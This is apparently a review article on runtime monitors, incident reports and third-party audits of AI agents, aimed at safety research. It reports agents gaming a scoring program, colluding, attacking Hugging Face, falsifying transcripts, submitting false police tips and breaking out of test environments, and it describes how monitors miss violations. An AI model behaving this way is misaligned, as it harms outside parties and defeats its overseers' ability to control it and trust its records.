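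Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that their setup guaranteed this perfect score. The monitor had exact information about which data each message contained, so it would block any violation of its four rules. Their test with imperfect information is more useful. When they hid 10% of the data categories from the monitor at random, up to 12% of violations got through, depending on the agent and the rule. When they hid 50%, up to 60% got through. Adding false categories at a rate of 10% made the monitor block up to 16% of harmless dialogues. The 10% error rate is assumed, though, and a real extractor might make most of its mistakes on the same kind of message.

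The researchers also gave the text of the law to GPT-4o-mini, the same model that ran the agents, and asked it to judge 251 of the violations. Its judgments matched their scoring in 88% of cases overall but only 71% of those about consent. They attribute the lower figure to ambiguity over when a purpose requires consent. A company and a regulator could therefore agree on every event in the trace and still disagree about whether the agent broke the law.

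### Two monitors on one run

In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (October 2026) ran two monitors on an agent that repairs a computer system after a fault and reports on the incident. The temporal monitor tracked the order of events, which doesn't require the text of every message, and required a recent approval and a recent backup before any repair. The content monitor checked where the report was going and whether it contained a secret key. Looking for secrets in a message doesn't require the message's history.

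Ferrando scripted 34 requests, six of them unsafe. With no monitor, all six went through. The temporal monitor and the content monitor each let two through when used alone, but together they stopped all six without blocking any of the 28 safe requests. One of the temporal monitor's misses was a secret report that somebody had labelled as harmless. The content monitor caught it because it checked the text instead of relying on the label. A second monitor can therefore make up for a labelling error, provided it doesn't depend on the same label.

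Six scripted requests can't give a failure rate, and no language model chose the actions in this test. Ferrando's second experiment is more useful to people designing monitors. The agent obtained approval for one incident and then tried to send a report about another. The monitors blocked the report when an identifier linked each event to its incident. When Ferrando removed the identifier, the report went out. When the temporal monitor received events from only one of the two software connections, it had no record of any approval and blocked both legitimate reports. Missing data can let violations through or cause false alarms, depending on what is missing.

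Ferrando also deals with a practical problem in exact monitoring. If a monitor counts a blocked attempt as a permanent violation, it may refuse everything the agent does afterwards. For example, the purchasing agent might ask once to pay too early and then never be able to pay anyone. Ferrando's gate checks the current request against the relevant history, so it can allow a later valid request, while the audit log keeps the failed attempt.

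### Alarms about failing tasks

Agents can also ruin a task without breaking any rule. For example, one agent might misread the total on an invoice and pass the wrong figure to three others. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an auditor to catch such mistakes while a group of agents is still working. After each step, the auditor receives only the run so far and must either let it continue or raise an alarm naming the faulty step and the agent responsible.

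The auditor looks for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned a failed run into a successful one. Zhang and colleagues collected about 2,300 runs on coding, mathematics and general tasks. They created some of the failures by putting a mistake into a successful run, letting the agents carry on, and keeping the result only if the task then failed. For runs that had failed naturally, language models proposed the decisive step and voted on it, so those labels are themselves judgments and may be wrong.

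The auditor has only seven billion parameters. In its first stage of training, it compared pairs of runs, one stopped just before the decisive error and the other just after. An earlier version trained without this stage classified everything as safe. The finished auditor's strict F1 score was 19.9% higher than that of the best commercial model tested, and its average error in locating the faulty step was a third as large. The comparison included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

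AgentForesight counts a run as safe if it succeeds and contains no mistake that would have changed the outcome. A run could therefore count as safe even if the purchasing agent paid a valid invoice without approval, because the task still succeeded. AgentForesight might help a deployer avoid wasted work, but a regulator would still need a rule monitor to check whether the agent followed the rules.

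### Changing the next action

Detecting a likely violation prevents nothing unless the system then changes what the agent does. In Alamdari and colleagues' intervention experiments, the monitor sampled possible continuations at each step and estimated the chance of a violation within the next three steps. If the risk was above a threshold, it used one of three methods:

- **Resampling.** The model generates five possible outputs, and the monitor picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
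- **Reminding.** The monitor adds what remains of the rule to the prompt, in plain English, and tells the model to check that it complies.
- **Substitution.** Another model chooses the next action. In the experiment this was the same model with a different prompt, which told it to follow the rules and didn't mention the task.

Suppose the purchasing agent is about to pay a $12,400 invoice that nobody has approved. One of five new outputs might be a message to the finance manager instead of a payment. A reminder might read, "You must not pay until the manager approves." A substitute whose only goal is to follow the rules would probably not pay, but it might not ask for approval either, because getting the invoice paid is not one of its goals.

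The researchers ran each method 40 times in each environment. In every combination of model and environment, at least one method led to fewer violations, but no single method was best everywhere. They found no significant loss in task scores, which measured deliveries in Trucks and progress through the task in the other two environments. They chart the violation rates and task scores but don't list the numbers.

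"No significant loss" is weak reassurance after 40 runs. If each run either passed or failed and about half passed, the margin of error would be roughly 15 percentage points, which could hide a serious drop. Alamdari and colleagues also chose models that still broke rules fairly often, so a stronger model would have less to gain. They report violations and task scores separately, so it isn't clear how many runs finished the task without breaking a rule.

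### AgentSpec: a trigger, a check and a response

Many company rules don't need temporal logic. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, who later built the predictive monitor ProbGuard, designed a short rule format for these cases. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and what to do if they hold. The purchasing agent's approval rule might look like this:

```
rule @large_payment
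trigger Payment
check
    amount_above_10000
    !already_approved
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent is about to make a payment above $10,000 that nobody has approved, the software asks a person to inspect it. A rule can also stop the agent, make it reconsider, or carry out a different action. Most accountants could read this rule, though a programmer has to write the code that decides whether `already_approved` is true.

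Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. It prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code, all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, and every traffic violation in the driving scenarios. Its checks took milliseconds.

People wrote those rules. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the household robots instead, 95.56% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. The model's driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. A deployer who uses model-written rules would therefore get few false alarms, which could make the rules look better than they are, but might miss more than a quarter of the hazards.

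These headline figures, like those for the Aegis gate, count the dangerous actions that the software stopped. They do not measure whether the agent then finishes its job in a permitted way.

### Safe success in 100 tasks

The safe success rate combines the two. It is the share of all tasks given to an agent that it completes correctly without breaking any stated rule. An agent that refuses every task therefore scores zero, even though it breaks no rules.

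Suppose the purchasing agent receives 100 large invoices. Without a monitor, it pays 60 correctly, but 20 of those payments lack the required approval. Its safe success rate is (60 − 20)/100, or 40%.

The manufacturer then adds a monitor that stops all 20 unapproved payments. In five of these cases the agent asks the manager, gets approval and pays. In the other 15 it gives up. The monitor also wrongly stops four of the 40 proper payments, and the agent gives up on those too. The final column shows a better agent, which recovers in 15 of the 20 cases.

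| | No monitor | Monitor, agent rarely recovers | Monitor, agent usually recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices paid correctly | 60 | 41 | 51 |
| Paid without approval | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Safe success rate** | **40%** | **41%** | **51%** |

With the weaker agent, the monitor stopped every unapproved payment, but the agent also paid almost a third fewer invoices. The safe success rate barely changed. The manufacturer may still want the monitor, because an unapproved payment can cost far more than an unpaid invoice, even though both count equally as failures in the safe success rate.

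### The "verifier tax"

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging result in this area. It tested agents on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with the same kinds of airline and shop tasks. A second language model, the verifier, checked each action against the company's policy before it ran. When it rejected an action, it explained why and the agent could try again. According to the review by Dantas and colleagues, blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings.

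The detailed results don't suggest that blocking ruined the agents' work. The table compares an agent without a verifier to one whose verifier knew the policy. All figures are percentages of tasks.

| Model and business | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
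| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Safe success for these two small models was close to zero without the verifier, and it stayed the same or rose slightly with it. The verifier failed to make the models safe, but the experiment doesn't show that it made them useless.

The 94% applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, and it is hard to reconcile with the table. Nearly all the shop tasks that this model completed with the verifier still contained a violation. Most of the model's violations involved invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer declined to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test software accepted this and opened an account. The researchers' audit program counts an invented identifier as a violation, but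 a verifier that only reads text has trouble determining where an identifier came from. The 94% probably covers mainly the kinds of violation that the verifier could recognise.

If so, the remedy is to improve the check rather than block less. Sah and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result. A program can do this exactly, without a language model's judgement. The gate would also have to accept details that customers provide.

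Sah and colleagues also report that agents recovered poorly after an intervention, completing at most about a fifth of tasks and almost none in the hardest settings. This is partly because the tasks were hard for these models anyway. Even when nothing went wrong, runs with a verifier succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% when the verifier rejected something and 7.7% when there was also a software error. Oddly, the system let the last action through after three rejections in a row, but this made little difference because it happened in only 28 runs.

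The meaning of "verifier tax" has also shifted. Sah and colleagues use it for the extra conversation and computing a verifier requires. Runs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as runs without one. Dantas and colleagues use the term for their finding that blocking unsafe actions doesn't produce safe, completed tasks.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ partly in what they count, so their figures could all be right about the same agent. AgentSpec counts actions, TRAC reports violations and task scores separately, and the τ-bench figures are for whole tasks, where a single violation means the task is failed.

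They also differ in what the agent can do after a block. ProbGuard's tests suggested that this matters, since its agent finished far more tasks when the monitor sent alerts than when it stopped the run at the same threshold. Soteria, built by He and colleagues, is designed to help the agent continue after a block. Before the agent acts, it writes a plan with branches for different situations, and a program called Dafny checks every branch against the rules. In one example, the agent plans to cancel a flight booking after checking that the customer made it within the last 24 hours. The plan doesn't check whether the customer has already flown, so Dafny rejects it and the agent has to revise it. During the run, a monitor blocks any forbidden action, and the agent can consult the plan for a permitted next step.

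The table gives the safe success rates with Claude Opus 4.6. Toolathlon is a separate benchmark of long tasks with files and documents.

| Method | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 54.0% | 38.6% | 9.3% |
| AgentSpec | 56.0% | 37.7% | 9.3% |
| Soteria | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |

In the shop, the agent completed fewer tasks safely with either ordinary guardrail than with none. This is much better evidence than the τ-bench result that blocking can hurt performance. Soteria's results suggest that a good plan can more than offset this loss. With Gemini 3 Flash on the airline tasks, an agent that had a plan but no monitor completed 38% of tasks safely and another 24% unsafely, for a total of 62%. When the researchers added the monitor, the agent still completed 62%, all of them safely.

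He and colleagues never tested Soteria's monitor without a plan, so they can't say exactly how much the plan contributes. They ran AgentSpec as a rival to their own system and had less reason than its developers to make it perform well. Soteria recorded no violations, but the researchers counted violations using the same rules its monitor enforces, and they corrected and added rules while checking the results. Soteria also reduced the share of Toolathlon tasks that Opus 4.6 completed, from 30.2% without a guardrail to 18.6%.

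Results also depend on the agent's model. Without any guardrail, the four models in the Soteria experiments completed 28% to 52% of airline tasks safely, while the two in the τ-bench study completed less than 1% safely. Stronger models probably explain much of this difference, but it is unclear how much, because the benchmarks and the definitions of a violation also changed. A deployer choosing a monitor should measure safe success with its own agent and rules, both with and without the monitor, because a monitor that helps one model might not help another.

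### How certain the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for nine main claims in this field using GRADE, a scale from medical research that runs from High through Moderate and Low to Very Low. They rated the evidence Moderate for two claims and Very Low for the other seven. The claim about the verifier tax was rated Very Low because it rests on a single study.

These grades apply to general claims, not to the quality of individual papers. Dantas and colleagues rated both AgentSpec and the τ-bench study as having a moderate risk of bias, which is respectable given that 12 of their 38 studies had a high risk. Even a careful study can be weak support for a claim about agents in general if it covers two small models and two simulated businesses.

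The review also has gaps. Its 38 studies do not include TRAC. When three of the reviewers repeated the search in September 2026, they found only 13 of the original 38, along with 11 others that all three would have included. Ten of those 11 were already available when the first search was done. A fuller search might have changed some of the grades.

A rating of Very Low means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. The Soteria results, published in November 2026, are different, but they come from another benchmark with different models and rules, so they neither replicate nor refute the τ-bench study. A replication would run stronger models on the same tasks with the same verifier and audit program, and add the check for invented identifiers in a separate set of runs.

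## Incident reports: who noticed what agents did, and how soon

Most agents in those experiments worked in simulated shops, kitchens and airlines, where a violation harmed nobody. In real use, an agent's mistake can reach a police force or another company's servers, and the damage depends partly on how soon somebody notices. Incident reports are the main evidence of how long that takes.

### How much agents can now do

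The rise in tools that act on the world, from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery for programs that use the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to tools. The search found 19,388 of these programs, known as servers, offering 177,436 tools. A language model then sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Fourteen people each checked 100 of the labels and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

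The two percentages are shares of downloads. Only 36% of the published tools were action tools, but developers downloaded these far more often than the rest. Stein had download figures for about a fifth of the servers. A download counts one installation, so a tool that somebody installs once and calls 10,000 times counts the same as one that somebody installs once and never runs. The figures also leave out the ready-made connectors in chatbots, and Stein warns that the downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

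They are therefore good evidence that developers increasingly equip agents to change things, but weaker evidence of how often agents do so. Software tools make up 90% of the downloads, and most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files. Tools for financial transactions are a small but fast-growing group with higher stakes.

### Five incidents compared

The table compares five cases from 2026. "Not given" means that the published account used here leaves the question open.

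| Incident | Who found it | How long it took | Evidence | Who learned of it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Claude model sends police a false murder tip | Anthropic | 72 days | Stored transcripts | The police, nine days later; the White House | Anthropic stopped the test and cut live internet access for internal evaluations |
| Claude models break into outside systems during security tests | Anthropic | Months | Stored transcripts | The organisations affected; the public | Anthropic added a real-time check that can block an action |
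| An internal agent at Meta exposes user and company data | Not given | Two hours | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed it first | Public seven days after the first recorded action | Hugging Face's reconstruction; later, agents' transcripts | Law enforcement; the public | OpenAI stopped relying on isolated test environments alone |
| OpenAI agents share answers on a German wiki | OpenAI and, separately, outside researchers | Not given | Public posts | The public, through the researchers | Activity fell a day after OpenAI found out |

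The Meta case has the shortest delay and the least detailed record. Srikumar and Nguyen describe it in one sentence, dating it to March and putting the exposure at two hours. An outsider can't tell from that sentence whether a monitor, an employee or chance ended the exposure, or whether Meta told the people whose data the agent had exposed.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On the night of 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model submitted the page's tip form, claiming to remember a person who matched the description. The page didn't describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and not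 trying to deceive anyone. The tip ended up in the site's spam, and no homicide investigator received it.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police therefore learned what had happened 81 days after the tip was sent, and Anthropic itself didn't know for the first 72. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable". Only better detection could have shortened the first 72 days, since a legal deadline for reporting could have shortened only the nine days after Anthropic found the tip.

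*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police learned of the incident only when Anthropic contacted them, and that they then found the tip in the site's files and confirmed that it had gone no further. They had no sign that a machine had written it, because the model had left the name and contact fields blank. An agent identifier attached to the request would have shown that the tip came from an agent.

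Anthropic found the tip during a much larger review of old transcripts. The review began in July with security tests that were supposed to have no internet access, and later expanded to include search tests on live websites and the company's own use of Claude, according to @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. A company that deleted its traces after 60 days would no longer have had the record.

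On 9 October Anthropic published the results in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report groups the conduct into four kinds: running commands on somebody else's server, submitting real forms, reaching restricted data, and getting round limits on a tool for fetching web pages. One model had a practice copy of a government form to fill in but submitted the real form instead. Claude agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

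Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. That may well be right, but outsiders can hardly check, because the report doesn't name the organisations. Anthropic gives the sensible reasons that some of them asked for anonymity and that the details could expose weaknesses in their systems. The exception is Philadelphia, whose police department published its own account a few hours before Anthropic's.

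The White House reacted more strongly. On the same day, officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

### What the attacked companies could see

The review had already found more serious incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to it. Anthropic began reading the transcripts on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April.

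The Fortune journalist Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three companies had not noticed the attacks. They presumably had some records, since the attacks reached their systems, but the records didn't help them until somebody told them where to look.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, which had happened in January. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model took control of a stranger's machine and viewed one person's personal information. Anthropic notified the affected party. If that party was an organisation, the person whose information the model saw still depended on the organisation to tell them.

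Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, was in a much better position. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attacking agents between 9 and 13 July, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. It published its account on 16 July, and OpenAI followed the next Tuesday (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face also went to law enforcement, which it could do only because it knew it had been attacked.

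Its reconstruction covers what the agents did to Hugging Face. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that the agents also used logins at four or more other services, so no single victim's records would cover everything they did. Hugging Face's servers also could not record the agents' reasoning, which somebody had to find by reading OpenAI's transcripts.

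### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders read some of them. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and from the messages the agents had sent each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the results.

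OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and meant to keep the agents apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they began working together on ways to fool the program that scored them. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR found from the transcripts that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked, so that they could cheat it. Early press reports had said that they wanted to steal the answers. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because better protection for the answers would not have removed the motive. Hugging Face could not have established that motive from its own side.

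METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes it saw were all small, but a monitor that trusted those transcripts would have checked commands that differed from the ones the agents ran. In October METR argued that companies should protect their observability tools, the software that records and displays what agents do, as critical security infrastructure.

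OpenAI also could not have counted on the agents to report each other. In its search, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, according to Platformer.

The investigation has several limits, most of which METR sets out itself:

- OpenAI chose the period to be examined and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was lost this way.
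- The transcripts were so long that the investigators handed much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the relevant activity was missing from the data.
- METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.
- While drafting, the investigators took into account that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting them in. They stand by their findings.

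OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. After METR pointed out gaps in the data in its second report, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a fuller set of transcripts.

A more important limit on what we can learn about who noticed and how soon is that METR's work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. It is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did, but it does not verify how OpenAI handled the discovery. Tech Policy Press, drawing on OpenAI's public account, says the activity went undetected for days.

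METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September. According to METR's summary, it covered the Hugging Face incident, patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had by then collected 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically and investigate the root causes of the worst ones. Independent researchers would lead or review those investigations, with permission to run the models and study the training data. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate its four security cases.

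Outside investigation still depends on an invitation. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams point out that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, a group of state attorneys general did tell OpenAI to preserve its records. That at least keeps the evidence available for a later investigator with more power.

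### The wiki that anyone could read

Outsiders could examine the "wiki incident" without special access, because the agents had left their messages on a public website. Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that researchers found about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Apparently, the agents were supposed to look things up on the web and had permission to read pages but not to write on them. They used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. This was in mid-June, some weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

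OpenAI also found out, and a day later the activity dropped sharply. The researchers think OpenAI probably intervened. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident and said it is working on a framework for when and how to disclose such cases.

Public posts are a poor substitute for a trace. The researchers could read what the agents wrote to each other, but had to infer what OpenAI had asked them to do. Until OpenAI confirmed where the agents came from, the researchers also had to rely on the agents' own statements, which anybody could have typed. The research lab Transluce recorded a crude, failed attack on the US Education Department's website, but The Insider can likewise describe the agents involved only as presumably linked to OpenAI.

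The wiki's operators could have read the posts at any time, like everyone else. They couldn't look up who was responsible or make the agents stop, although they could presumably have deleted the posts.

### Why these cases don't give a rate

Dividing Anthropic's four security incidents by the 481 million transcripts it scanned, a figure from The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, gives an almost meaningless rate of less than one in 100 million. Anthropic was looking for models that had reached the open internet, and many of the transcripts may come from runs in which that was impossible. When Anthropic widened the review to other settings, it found other kinds of misconduct.

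Public databases don't solve the problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that labels news articles, so a count of its entries depends as much on press coverage as on what agents did. One of its entries, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), covers both OpenAI's and Anthropic's security incidents.

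An expert cited in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. The known cases make this plausible, since two of three hacked companies did not notice the attack and the police mistook a machine's message for ordinary spam.

The sample is also skewed, since four of the five cases involve two AI companies and most of those happened during tests. These companies keep large archives of transcripts and employ people to search them. A manufacturer that uses an AI agent for purchasing may do neither, so the lack of reports from such businesses is weak evidence that their agents behave well.

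### Would a real-time check have stopped them?

Whether a monitor would have stopped the false murder tip in the Philadelphia case depends on the rule it enforced. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A monitor that enforced those exact prohibitions might have let the tip through, unless its labelling function classified a false murder tip as destructive. The rule "submit no forms on live websites" would have been easy to enforce, but it is also easy to think of such a rule after the incident.

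In a related case, Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the right rule, which was to fill in forms but stop before the final submission. The model still submitted several forms because it expected another confirmation page. A monitor could have blocked those submissions only if it recognised the final button, which the model had failed to do.

The security tests are even less informative about monitoring, because Anthropic ran them without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

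Companies could test such a check on past incidents by replaying the stored transcripts one step at a time, mixed with thousands of harmless runs. They would count how many incidents the check stops before any harm and how many harmless runs it interrupts. For the Hugging Face attack, they would also need records that the agents could not alter.

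## Case reports: what independent assessors have been allowed to see

OpenAI gave METR access only after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Many researchers want outsiders to have that kind of access routinely, before anything goes wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this. It defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. It counts general-purpose systems as "frontier" if they are no more than a year behind the best.

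Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It was founded on the principle that AI companies shouldn't assess their own work (Fortune, 2026).

### The argument for outside auditors

Brundage and colleagues argue that making companies publish more is not enough, because some of the important facts should stay secret. A developer has good reasons not to publish its model's weights, its customers' data or the details of its tests for weapons knowledge. Much of the remaining material would mean little to non-experts. An auditor can read all this in confidence and publish a conclusion, as accountants do with a company's books.

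The company's own experts could read it too, but they work for a firm that wants to release products quickly and must also decide whether those products are too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues think this pressures safety teams to approve products early, and that close-knit teams tend to explain away warnings. They cite government testers in Britain and the United States, who found problems before release that developers then fixed. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, for which regulators left too much of the certification to the manufacturer.

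Hiring an outsider doesn't guarantee a better result. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, which had auditors, as a warning about firms that earn most of their money from a few large clients. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that carry out assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for them.

### Four levels of assurance

An assessor could report finding no serious problem after three weeks of testing or after three years of unrestricted access to the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell the difference.

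| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost | Feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to several systems, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
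| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That nobody has compromised the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has an entirely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

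The costs are rough guesses, and the last two dates assume heavy investment. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies.

The levels are for developers, but the purchasing agent illustrates how they differ. At AAL-1, an auditor would read the manufacturer's approval policy, interview the finance manager and try some test invoices. At AAL-2, the auditor would pull a sample of real payments and look for the matching approvals. At AAL-3, the auditor would see every payment as it happened. At AAL-4, the auditor would also search for a second bank account that nobody had mentioned. The first two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but probably not fraud.

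Low-level audits also tend to mislead because correct findings about the tested system may not apply to the developer's other systems. A developer runs many versions at once, and some are internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of an agent that chains many tool calls.

### Findings that lapse

Because systems change often, an audit can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If one of those conditions changed materially, the finding would be downgraded automatically until someone reviewed it. Aviation rules similarly require a company that no longer meets the conditions of its certificate to apply to amend it.

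Some things would need checking more often than others. Auditors might examine a company's safety culture once or twice a year, and review a training run, a release or an incident when it happens. Software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as configuration and the behaviour of the public interface, and raise an alert when they drift from what the auditor certified.

Suppose an auditor certifies that the purchasing agent can't pay more than $10,000 without approval. If the manufacturer raises the limit to $20,000 or swaps the model, the software detects the change and suspends the certificate. This is useful, but it mostly checks whether the system has changed, so an agent with the certified settings could still make a forbidden payment.

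Nobody has settled how big a change must be to suspend the certificate. Customers will learn to ignore suspensions if every small update triggers one, but if only a new model does, the manufacturer could loosen one permission a week all year and keep its certificate.

Cotra (2026), who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worrying that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. This objection seems right about loss of control. It is weaker for narrower questions that an auditor could answer today, such as whether a company followed its own release procedure or whether the model it tested is the one it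 deployed.

### Four developers in one month

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside the companies. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any human knowing or permitting it.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, which companies normally hide or summarise. Each also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored it, and how fast the work was progressing. METR also ran its own tests, which according to its *Progress Report* (2026) included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

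METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. The agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement. On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied.

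METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months as the agents improved.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

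But the companies kept a good deal of control over the evidence. They could redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also leave without public notice at any point before it approved its disclosures, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

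METR acknowledges that, because it depends on good relations with the companies, it was slow to contest redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions. The report is good evidence about these agents as a group, but by design it offers little to a customer who wants to know which of the four companies is safest.

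### Transcripts and checkpoints

Six months later, METR asked for more access. Its October 2026 proposal for alignment assessment includes a broad survey of how models misbehave, which would require transcripts to search and models to run. METR's plan for investigating the root causes of single incidents also calls for transcripts, as well as interviews with employees, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

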